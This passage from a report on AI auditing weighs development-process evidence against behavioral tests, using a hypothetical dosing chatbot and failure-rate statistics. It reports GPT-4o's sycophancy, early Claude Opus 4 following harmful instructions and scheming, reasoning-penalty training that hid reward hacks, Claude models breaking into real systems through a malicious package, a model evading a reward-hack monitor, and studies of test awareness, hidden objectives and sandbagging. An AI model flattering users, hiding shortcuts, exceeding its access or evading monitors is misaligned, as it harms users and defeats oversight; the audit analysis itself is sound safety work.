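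### The spread and control risk

Even when a developer follows a process correctly, the resulting model could behave in a range of ways, and only experiments can show how wide that range is. If every model would fail a criterion without controls, inherent risk is 100%, and control risk is the share of models that fail even though the developer followed the process.

For the BERT copies, this share depends on the criterion. If the criterion is a score of at least 83% on the standard questions, all 100 copies pass. An auditor could then be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of further copies would fail, because with a true failure rate of 3%, the chance of no failures in 100 copies is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Evidence that the developer had followed the same process again would justify assessing control risk as low, even if the auditor had not tested the new copy.

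If passing requires getting at least half of the swapped sentences right, some copies pass and others fail. The process was the same for all of them, so an auditor could not tell from the records whether the copy the developer was about to release would pass.

The chatbot's developer probably has only one finished model. The developer could repeat the fine-tuning ten times with different seeds, which would cost far less than repeating the pretraining, and ask all ten versions the same dosing questions. Suppose the criterion allowed errors in up to 1% of answers. If the versions' error rates all fell between 0.4% and 0.6%, the auditor would have some reason to expect a similar rate from the next version made the same way. If they ranged from 0.3% to 4%, the auditor would have to test each version. Because the ten versions would share one pretraining run, the auditor could not learn from them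 how much the error rate might change if the developer pretrained a new model.

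## Development failures at AI companies and what caught them

Researchers designed most of the experiments above to look for problems. AI companies have also described problems that arose while they were building real products. Their accounts often include what the development process required and how someone noticed the problem, so they give some idea of whether an auditor would have done better to examine the controls or test the model.

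### GPT-4o's agreeable update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release checks.

OpenAI staff tested the model on sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. They also ran safety tests that could block a release. These tests mostly concerned malicious users, but some covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage.

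The model's results on the question sets generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because the trial users had responded well.

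OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. One of them rewarded answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reviewer who approved the changes one at a time could easily have missed this, as with the datasets that Clarke and colleagues mixed.

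An auditor who tested whether OpenAI's controls had operated would probably have found nothing wrong, because staff carried out the steps and the people deciding on the release knew about the dissent. Testing the design of the controls would have been more useful. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and an auditor who compared those rules with the list of release tests would have seen that no test covered it. That would have been a good reason to test for sycophancy, but it would not have shown that this update was worse than the last.

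A behavioral test for sycophancy would probably have found the problem. Researchers had published one in 2023 that checks, among other things, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user doubts it. Finding the update's worse behaviors, such as encouraging anger, might have required different questions. The health chatbot could have a similar flaw. It might give the right dose when asked but back down when a parent insists that a double dose worked last time, and ordinary dosing questions would miss this.

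### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published a *system card*, a report on a model's testing and risks, for Claude Opus 4. The most concerning problem Anthropic found in testing was that early versions of the model obeyed clearly harmful standing instructions. When told to act as a dark-web shopping assistant, they tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material in a simulated market. When told to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, they complied in almost every case.

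While investigating, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful standing instructions. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the assessment, said the tests had begun to show the problem before a colleague pointed out that the team seemed to have forgotten data it had already prepared. He attributed the mistake at least partly to a typo in a configuration file.

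A test of controls could have caught this before anyone ran the model. An auditor would compare the datasets the developer planned to use with those the training program loaded, much as a financial auditor uses shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

Anthropic does not think the missing dataset was the only cause, though, and correcting the behavior took several different changes to the safety training. An auditor who found the omission and saw the developer fix it might have concluded that the problem was solved. More testing was needed to establish that the final version complied with the sham-medicine instructions about as rarely as earlier Claude models did.

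Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, to examine an early version. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic believes that obedience to harmful instructions explained most, but not all, of this behavior. Anthropic had no Apollo results for the final model, so it based its view that the final model behaved much like other released models on its own tests of similar scenarios. An auditor would have had to decide whether those tests were similar enough to replace rerunning Apollo's.

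The testing also revealed that an early version sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from one of Anthropic's published experiments. Anthropic traced this to the pretraining data, which contained about 150,000 transcripts of that experiment without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional. Further training removed most of the behavior.

Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for Claude Opus 4, because the model had been exposed to the transcripts. An auditor who had only the test scores would not have known to discount them.

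### Graders that could see the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. If the grader in reinforcement learning also sees the reasoning and penalizes any mention of a shortcut, the model may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. Google and Anthropic generally try to avoid this kind of training.

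Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while hacking-related features of the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

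If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as those features did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would increase from 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. An auditor who just counted hacking terms would think that cheating had dropped by more than half, when it had increased by a quarter.

A behavioral test that judged the solutions themselves could have found the hacks, but finding the cause required knowing what information the grader had access to. The quoted passage doesn't explain how Google noticed the error, so the case is better evidence of the harm such an error can do than of what catches it.

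Anthropic made a similar error in training models that it did use. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that the code that calculates rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The error affected office tasks, tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

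Behavioral tests are poorly suited to catching an error like this, because its main effect may be to make the model's reasoning less informative to the people testing it. Inspecting the process would have been much more effective. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that someone who checked 100 random samples of the reward code's inputs would likely have caught the error, if they knew to look for the model's reasoning there.

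If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of including none of them, and a sample of 36 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But a separate error in Claude Opus 4.6 had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, and a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including one of those.

Redwood Research therefore also suggests an automated test, in which a program changes only the reasoning in a sample episode and checks whether the reward changes. An auditor could run this on every type of training task instead of relying on a random sample. Redwood estimates that one person could have set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks, but acknowledges that this estimate involves some guesswork about how Anthropic works internally.

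An auditor who found the error would need to test the model at least as much as before. They should give less weight to any test that depended on reading the model's reasoning, and would need more tests of its actions.

### Break-ins that pre-release testing did not predict

Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information, provide the clearest example of a review of records finding what testing had missed. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 stored transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe.

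The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

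Anthropic says its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. A behavioral test could therefore detect the problem, but only after someone thought of the right scenario.

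These records were logs of what the models had done, which governance audits don't usually rely on. Searching them was closer to finishing a behavioral test than to checking a sign-off. An ordinary test of controls, such as trying to open an outside web page from inside the exercise, would have revealed the internet connection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it would also have left the models' recklessness undiscovered.

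Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos 5's training to find out why the model had explained away the evidence that its surroundings were real, but could not identify a single root cause. If a developer with all its own records cannot explain a behavior after seeing it, an outside auditor is unlikely to predict such a behavior from the same records.

Process evidence provided an early clue about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring detected some reward hacking during training, but staff could not tell what it would mean in real use. The company then began using the model internally without knowing how risky it was. The most concerning behaviors appeared during that early use, not in the company's evaluations.

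In Anthropic's tests, a key component of this monitoring detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. When Claude Mythos Preview could rewrite the transcripts repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the hacks it rewrote fell below that threshold. The 90% figure applies to known kinds of hack during training, not to failures in the finished model.

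### Why the cases cannot be counted as votes

| Failure | What a test of controls could have found | What a behavioral test could have found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | That no release test covered it | The sycophancy, with the right questions |
| Claude Opus 4's missing dataset | The omission, before training | The obedience to harmful instructions, but not its causes |
| Google's penalty on reasoning | What the grader could see | The hacks, if the test judged the solutions |
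| Anthropic's exposed reasoning | The exposure, from a few dozen episodes | Probably very little |
| Break-ins during exercises | The open internet connection | The recklessness, in a scenario nobody had written |

These judgments benefit from hindsight. In mid-April 2025, an auditor of GPT-4o would have had to pick sycophancy from a long list of traits that might go wrong. A hundred samples could have revealed the exposed reasoning in Anthropic's training, but only to an auditor who already knew it was a problem.

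The companies also investigated themselves and chose what to publish. Three of the five cases come from Anthropic, which may reflect its openness more than the quality of its work. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

All five cases are known because someone noticed a problem. Users and testers can see bad behavior, but an error in the training process may leave no visible trace, so published cases probably underrepresent errors that only a process check would find. Successful controls also get little attention. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff found and fixed many faults in its training tasks, but the company has not measured what share of faults this review catches. No one can count the failures that both kinds of check missed, either.

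## What behavioral testing alone cannot show

Behavioral tests would probably not have revealed that Anthropic's reward code could read its models' reasoning. Testing also has more general weaknesses, and these are the best argument for process evidence. The easiest to quantify is the very large number of tests an auditor needs to rule out a rare failure.

### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

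Suppose the criterion allows the health chatbot to exceed the maximum dose in fewer than one in 1,000 answers. The auditor asks n questions, and every answer is acceptable. As with a financial auditor's sample of payments, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ if each answer has the same independent chance p of being wrong. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%:

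(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the auditor needs 2,995 questions. When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, so a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many questions. The table also gives the working time a pharmacist would need to check the answers at one a minute.

| Failure rate to rule out | Questions needed, with no wrong answers | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
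| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 25 years |

Two thousand correct answers would not be enough for the second row, because a chatbot that gets one in 1,000 wrong would still pass 2,000 questions about 14% of the time. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the criterion requires, has a 26% chance of failing by giving at least one wrong dose in 2,995 answers. An auditor who wants to tolerate one wrong dose needs about 4,740 questions.

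Even one in 1,000 may be too many. If users ask 100,000 dosing questions a day, that rate means 100 excessive doses a day.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

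Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 1.1 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 1.3 years for one that handles one input a day. The chatbot is closer to this exception because its criterion is a rate per answer and the auditor can run thousands of conversations at once.

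Grading is the bottleneck in testing the chatbot. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. An automatic grader would save most of the pharmacist's time, but it would make mistakes too. If it missed a random tenth of the excessive doses, the auditor would need about 3,330 questions instead of 2,995. If it always missed the same kind of error, no number of questions would be enough to detect errors of that kind.

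Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate how much confidence a run without failures justifies. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it work for a time t₀, the chance that it will work for a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). If we count answers instead of hours, then after 3,000 answers without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also be free of failures and a 10% chance that the next 27,000 will be. To expect much more than this, the observer needs good reasons for confidence before testing starts.

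Finding and fixing errors also gets slower as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures to be confident in the fix. This is a serious problem for chatbots because retraining one to correct a wrong dose may change its answers to many other questions.

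### When the tests differ from real use

The calculation above applies only to questions like the ones the auditor asked. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of inputs in real use, and that testers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Suppose 2% of users ask their dosing questions in Spanish, and the chatbot gets a tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. An auditor who writes all the questions in English will find no errors, whether there are 3,000 questions or 3 million.

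An auditor can draw test questions from real conversations, but then depends on the developer's logs. If the developer's software logs only the English version of the product, a random sample from the logs will leave out the versions in other languages. The auditor therefore has to test the controls over the logs first, as a financial auditor does before picking overdue invoices from a computer-generated list. The auditor can't use this method before the launch, because there are no logs to sample.

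Process evidence is also needed to show whether the product people use later is the system that was tested. Checking the change log and the fingerprint of the parameter file takes much less work than repeating the whole test.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures measure how well models recognize tests when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested or change their behavior as a result.

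If a model behaves better in tests than in live use, asking more questions of the same kind only makes the auditor more confident in a misleading result. A sample of answers from live use would be better evidence, if the logs are reliable.

### Causes that are hard to find from the answers

An auditor who knows which tendency to look for can write questions about it. Discovering a tendency that nobody has described is harder, particularly if the model learned to hide it during training.

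In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only use the model as an ordinary user would.

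This is some evidence that the extra access helped, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have failed for other reasons. The other three had both the parameters and the data, so their success doesn't clearly show that training records alone are valuable.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger and more repeatable test. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and trained them to be much less open about it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate was 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the investigated model to continue.

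Tools that read the models' internal calculations did worse than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. Access to a model's internals is therefore not automatically an advantage. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, so the experiment did not test how much the data would have helped.

One of the cases suggests that access to the training data would help an auditor. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the models. It had more success with a tool that made the model write the user's next message. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like the users in its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs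 on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor who could read the training conversations might have thought of the same comparison immediately.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied biases closer to the health chatbot's work. They trained models to prefer lower doses for Asian patients, more aggressive treatment for young patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, starting with ten biased answers from each. It was most successful with the racial bias and least with the age bias. Tools for reading or altering the models' internal calculations all helped with the racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding the age bias.

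The chatbot's auditor could easily miss a bias toward low doses. A dose that is too low never exceeds the maximum, so it would pass every test of the criterion. To find the bias, the auditor would have to ask pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's ethnicity, and would need a reason to try this. In a real audit, the auditor would not start with ten biased answers.

Behavioral tests can understate a model's abilities, and this can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify models that other researchers had trained to underperform on tests. Without knowing how the models had been trained, the team could not reliably tell the underperforming ones from harmless ones, even with access to the models' internals. Further training on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability, but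 it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

These experimenters deliberately planted the behaviors and often tried to make them hard to find, so their success rates are not estimates of how often auditors would miss a flaw that arose by accident.

### Whether someone followed a procedure

When an audit criterion concerns a procedure, testing the system's outputs provides the wrong kind of evidence. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article about computerized decisions such as tax audits and visa lotteries. They want people to be able to verify *procedural regularity*, meaning that the same announced rules applied to everyone.

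Suppose an official says that a program picked the winners of a visa lottery at random. Any list of winners could come from an honest draw, so the list alone can't show whether the official reran the program until a favored applicant won. Similarly, the developer of a chatbot that picks tokens partly at random could run an evaluation twenty times and report only the best score.

Kroll and colleagues also argue, correctly, that no amount of testing can make an observer certain of what a program will do with an untested input, but an auditor seldom needs certainty. If the criterion is a failure rate, 2,995 representative questions can provide 95% confidence that the chatbot meets it, even though they don't reveal how it would answer any particular new question. The argument is much stronger for a criterion such as "pharmacists review all medical training data", which the chatbot's correct answers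 cannot confirm.

Publishing a program's code does not solve the problem either. Kroll and colleagues point out that when a system learns from data, its code reveals the learning method but not the rule it learned. If the system keeps learning while in use, any disclosure is soon out of date.

They propose designing the system so that others can check the procedure later. One of their tools is a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that an organization computes from a file and publishes. The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but when the organization later discloses the file, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. The chatbot's developer could commit to the evaluation questions, the model and the random seeds before running the evaluation. An auditor could then check that the developer had not swapped in easier questions or more favorable seeds afterward.

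A commitment doesn't show that the questions were any good. As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, an organization can follow a bad rule consistently.

### Why these limits do not make process evidence a substitute

All these weaknesses are good reasons to collect process evidence as well as run tests. But a pharmacist's sign-off does not tell us more about how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose just because that error is rare and hard to test for. Financial auditors must test controls when substantive procedures alone cannot provide enough evidence, but the controls still have to address the risk in question.

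Littlewood and Strigini find that a developer's good record provides only a little of the prior confidence their calculation requires. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A developer whose last eight chatbots all met the dosing criterion would have a 90% chance of meeting it with the ninth, which is far from enough to support a claim about one-in-a-million failures.

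Even the 90% depends on the ninth chatbot being similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Someone would also have to establish that the first eight met the criterion, by testing them or watching them in use. In their analysis, adding a clean test of the new product to a good record increases confidence, but not dramatically.

Others have been similarly cautious about predicting reliability from development records. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on methods based on "developmental metrics", such as the rate at which developers find defects, because the results of the available methods did not deserve confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders who review a developer's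 evaluation methods without rerunning the tests can find gaps in what the tests cover, but cannot catch implementation errors or problems that appear only when someone runs the tests.

Training data is more useful for suggesting a hidden behavior than for confirming it. An auditor who finds many conversations with Anthropic researchers in the data has a good reason to test how the model treats those researchers. The auditor still has to run the test, because identical training data can produce models that behave differently.

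For rare failures, the developer can sometimes change the product so that the auditor has less to prove. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around a program so that safety does not depend on the program being extremely reliable. The chatbot's developer could add a filter that looks up each dose in the formulary. If the auditor tested 2,995 drafts and found no excessive doses, the auditor could conclude that fewer than one in 1,000 drafts contain one. If the filter then caught all 299 excessive doses in a test set, the auditor could conclude that it misses fewer than one in 100. Together, these results would suggest fewer than one in 100,000 answers reach users with an excessive dose. This would take about 3,300 tests instead of 300,000.

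This works only if the filter catches the chatbot's real errors as often as it catches planted ones, and an auditor who saw 2,995 error-free answers has no real errors to test it on. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. For example, a dose written as "two and a half of the small spoons" might confuse both the chatbot and the filter.

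## Calculating how much testing process evidence can replace

Process evidence can make an auditor fairly confident in a system before running any tests. The auditor can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how many tests this confidence can replace.

### A chatbot that is either good or bad

Suppose the health chatbot is either good, recommending more than the maximum dose once in 100,000 answers, or bad, doing so once in 1,000. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance that it is bad. After studying the developer's records, the auditor estimates a *prior* probability g that the chatbot is good. The auditor then asks n representative questions and finds no excessive doses.

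Before the test, the odds that the chatbot is bad are (1 − g) / g. A good chatbot gives an acceptable answer with probability 0.99999 and a bad one with probability 0.999, so each acceptable answer lowers the odds very slightly. After n of them, the odds are:

((1 − g) / g) × (0.999 / 0.99999)ⁿ

A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The auditor can therefore stop when:

n ≥ ln(19 × (1 − g) / g) / ln(0.99999 / 0.999)

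| Starting probability that the chatbot is good | Questions needed, with no excessive doses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | none |

An auditor who starts at 50% confidence saves almost nothing compared with the 2,995 questions needed without any process evidence. Starting at 80% saves nearly half the questions. At 95%, the auditor has met the target before asking any questions, so the opinion would rest on process evidence alone.

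The result depends on whether the records justify the starting figure. If they justify only 50% but the auditor assumes 80%, the auditor will stop after 1,574 questions and report a 5% risk when the risk is 17%. An auditor who assumes 95% will do no testing and accept a 50% risk. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) warn that experts who judge software by the quality of its development process often underestimate the uncertainty.

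Testing can quickly overturn a favorable prior. A bad chatbot is 100 times as likely as a good one to give an excessive dose, so one such answer multiplies the odds that the chatbot is bad by about 100. The auditor would then need roughly 4,650 acceptable answers to bring the odds back to where they were.

The audit risk model would require only 2,302 questions in the 50% case, because it limits a different risk, the chance that a chatbot is both bad and passes. If half of 1,000 chatbots were bad, about 50 bad ones would pass that test, which is the intended 5% of all chatbots. But about 489 good ones would pass too, so 9% of the chatbots that passed would be bad, and this is the percentage that matters to people who rely on a clean opinion.

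### Assuming the worst prior that fits

A real chatbot's failure rate could be anything from zero to one, and few auditors could give a sensible probability for every possible rate. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they need to state only one or two beliefs. They then use whichever prior compatible with those beliefs leads to the worst conclusion.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a safety system fails at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, and says nothing else about its failure rate. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this puts 99% probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% on a system that always fails. The expected failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.05%, which is about 21 times the expert's 1 in 2,000 bound.

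After only 50 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected rate falls to 0.057%, because the tests rule out a system that always fails, a possibility that would otherwise dominate the calculation. But no number of failure-free tests can bring the worst case below 0.05%, because the expert expressed no confidence in any lower rate.

The expert could get past this limit by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably do so for a very simple design that has passed some formal verification. An auditor might accept that possibility for a filter that looks up doses in a table, but hardly for a language model.

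Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatality to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, human drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The prior belief was that the car had met an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers.

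| Method | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| Conservative inference, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Standard statistics without a prior, as in an earlier RAND study | 275 million |
| Conservative inference, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

Strong prior confidence reduces the driving required by three quarters, but if confidence is weak, the method requires more driving than standard statistics. The reduction also depends on having no fatalities during testing. After 43 fatalities, even an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to support a similar claim, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

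The chatbot figures come from the same formula. An auditor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and has no other beliefs about it, needs 1,574 clean answers to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the true rate lies between those two rates. The simple example is therefore also the worst case, so its dependence on the starting figure is harder to dismiss as a result of oversimplification.

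Zhao and colleagues assumed the 90% confidence for self-driving cars and did not base it on how developers train the driving software. They suggest that it could come from simpler safety subsystems that back up the learned software, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these subsystems by conventional methods if they don't use machine learning. In AI control terms, this is confidence in a runtime control.

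Zhao and colleagues also considered a car that has completed its 69 million miles and then receives new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and if the assessor is 80% confident, about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the original version needed, because the assessor was more confident in that version's safety than in the new version being no worse. A chatbot's auditor would face the same problem after retraining, because a review of the changes may show that the new version is probably no worse but can seldom make that certain.

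Assumptions meant to be conservative can make results too optimistic. The worst prior for an expected failure rate differs from the worst prior for confidence in an upper limit, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other has this effect. Missing detail in the test data can have the same effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that count failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, and found that even assessors who tried to use these records cautiously could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chatbot's test log should therefore record whether each wrong dose was too high or too low.

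### When the developer and the auditor miss the same failures

The calculations so far assume that the auditor's tests provide new information, but the tests may not if they have the same blind spots as the developer's evaluation.

Suppose 1,000 chatbots each have a serious dosing fault, and the developers' evaluations and the auditor's test each detect 90% of such faults. The evaluations will miss the fault in 100 chatbots. If the auditor's test misses faults independently of the evaluations, it will miss 10 of those 100, so 1% of the faulty chatbots will pass both checks. But if the auditor uses the developers' questions, all 100 will pass again, which is 10% of the faulty chatbots.

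Writing new questions helps, but the two tests may still not be independent. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 faulty chatbots have ordinary faults and 100 have unusual ones, and each test misses 2% of the ordinary faults and 82% of the unusual ones. Each test still misses 100 faults. The first misses 18 ordinary and 82 unusual faults, and of those, the second also misses almost none of the ordinary ones but about 67 of the unusual ones. About 68 faulty chatbots pass both tests, nearly seven times the 10 expected if the tests were independent.

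As in the audit risk model, the second miss rate must be the rate for faults that the first test missed, which is 68% here. Although the PCAOB calls the model's factors "independent risks", auditors seem to take some dependence into account. Messier, an accounting professor, reports that auditors' assessments of inherent risk and control risk, both judgments about the company, were positively correlated. For an AI system, the link between the developer's tests and the auditor's own is more troublesome.

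An auditor can also count the same evidence twice. In the simple example, 1,400 clean answers raise the probability that the chatbot is good from 50% to 80%. Suppose those answers came from the developer's evaluation, so the auditor starts at 80%. If 1,400 of the auditor's 1,574 questions repeat the developer's, the two evaluations together include only 1,574 different questions, and the chance that the chatbot is bad is 17%.

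The auditor's questions can overlap with each other too. If 1,580 questions consist of 158 questions in ten wordings each, and the chatbot treats all ten wordings alike, they provide only as much evidence as 158 questions. An auditor who initially saw a 20% chance that the chatbot was bad would lower that estimate only to about 18%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be related in this way.

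### When a second argument adds little

Combining process evidence with behavioral tests might seem to avoid shared blind spots, because they are different kinds of argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, mathematically examined a similar combination used to support the claim that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

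The first argument was a long series of tests without a failure. Its weakness was that the *oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each output is right, might be faulty and overlook failures. The second argument was a formal verification that the system met its written specification, but the specification might be wrong.

In one example, the doubt about the claim was 12% with either argument alone and 4.5% with both. This is a useful improvement, but 4.5% is about three times the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give. In another example, where a wrong specification made a faulty oracle four times as likely, adding verification to the tests reduced the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

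Adding a successful argument can even lower confidence. In a third example, 10,006 clean tests alone gave 99.96% confidence in the claim and successful verification alone gave 96.6%, but the two together gave only 96.7%.

This happened because the successful verification raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright assumed that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification, and their numbers implied that only about one system in 100 would pass against a correct one. A wrong specification usually came with a faulty oracle, so the pass also cast doubt on the 10,006 clean tests.

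The health chatbot could have a similar weakness if its pharmacists and its automatic grader use the same dosing table. Even if the pharmacists approve every document and the grader passes every answer, the auditor can't tell from these results whether the doses are right or the table is out of date. The auditor could find out by checking the table against the current national formulary.

Littlewood and Wright found these examples by numerical search. They acknowledge that real experts may not hold the beliefs the examples assume, and they take no position on whether such reversals occur in practice. The third example assumes near certainty that the specification is correct. They found no example in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, though in one case 19,921 clean tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

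For an AI audit, the smaller-than-expected gains matter more than the reversals. An auditor who multiplies the doubt left by the records by the doubt left by the tests will probably be overconfident, and needs to check which assumptions the records and tests share.

### What data would justify a starting figure

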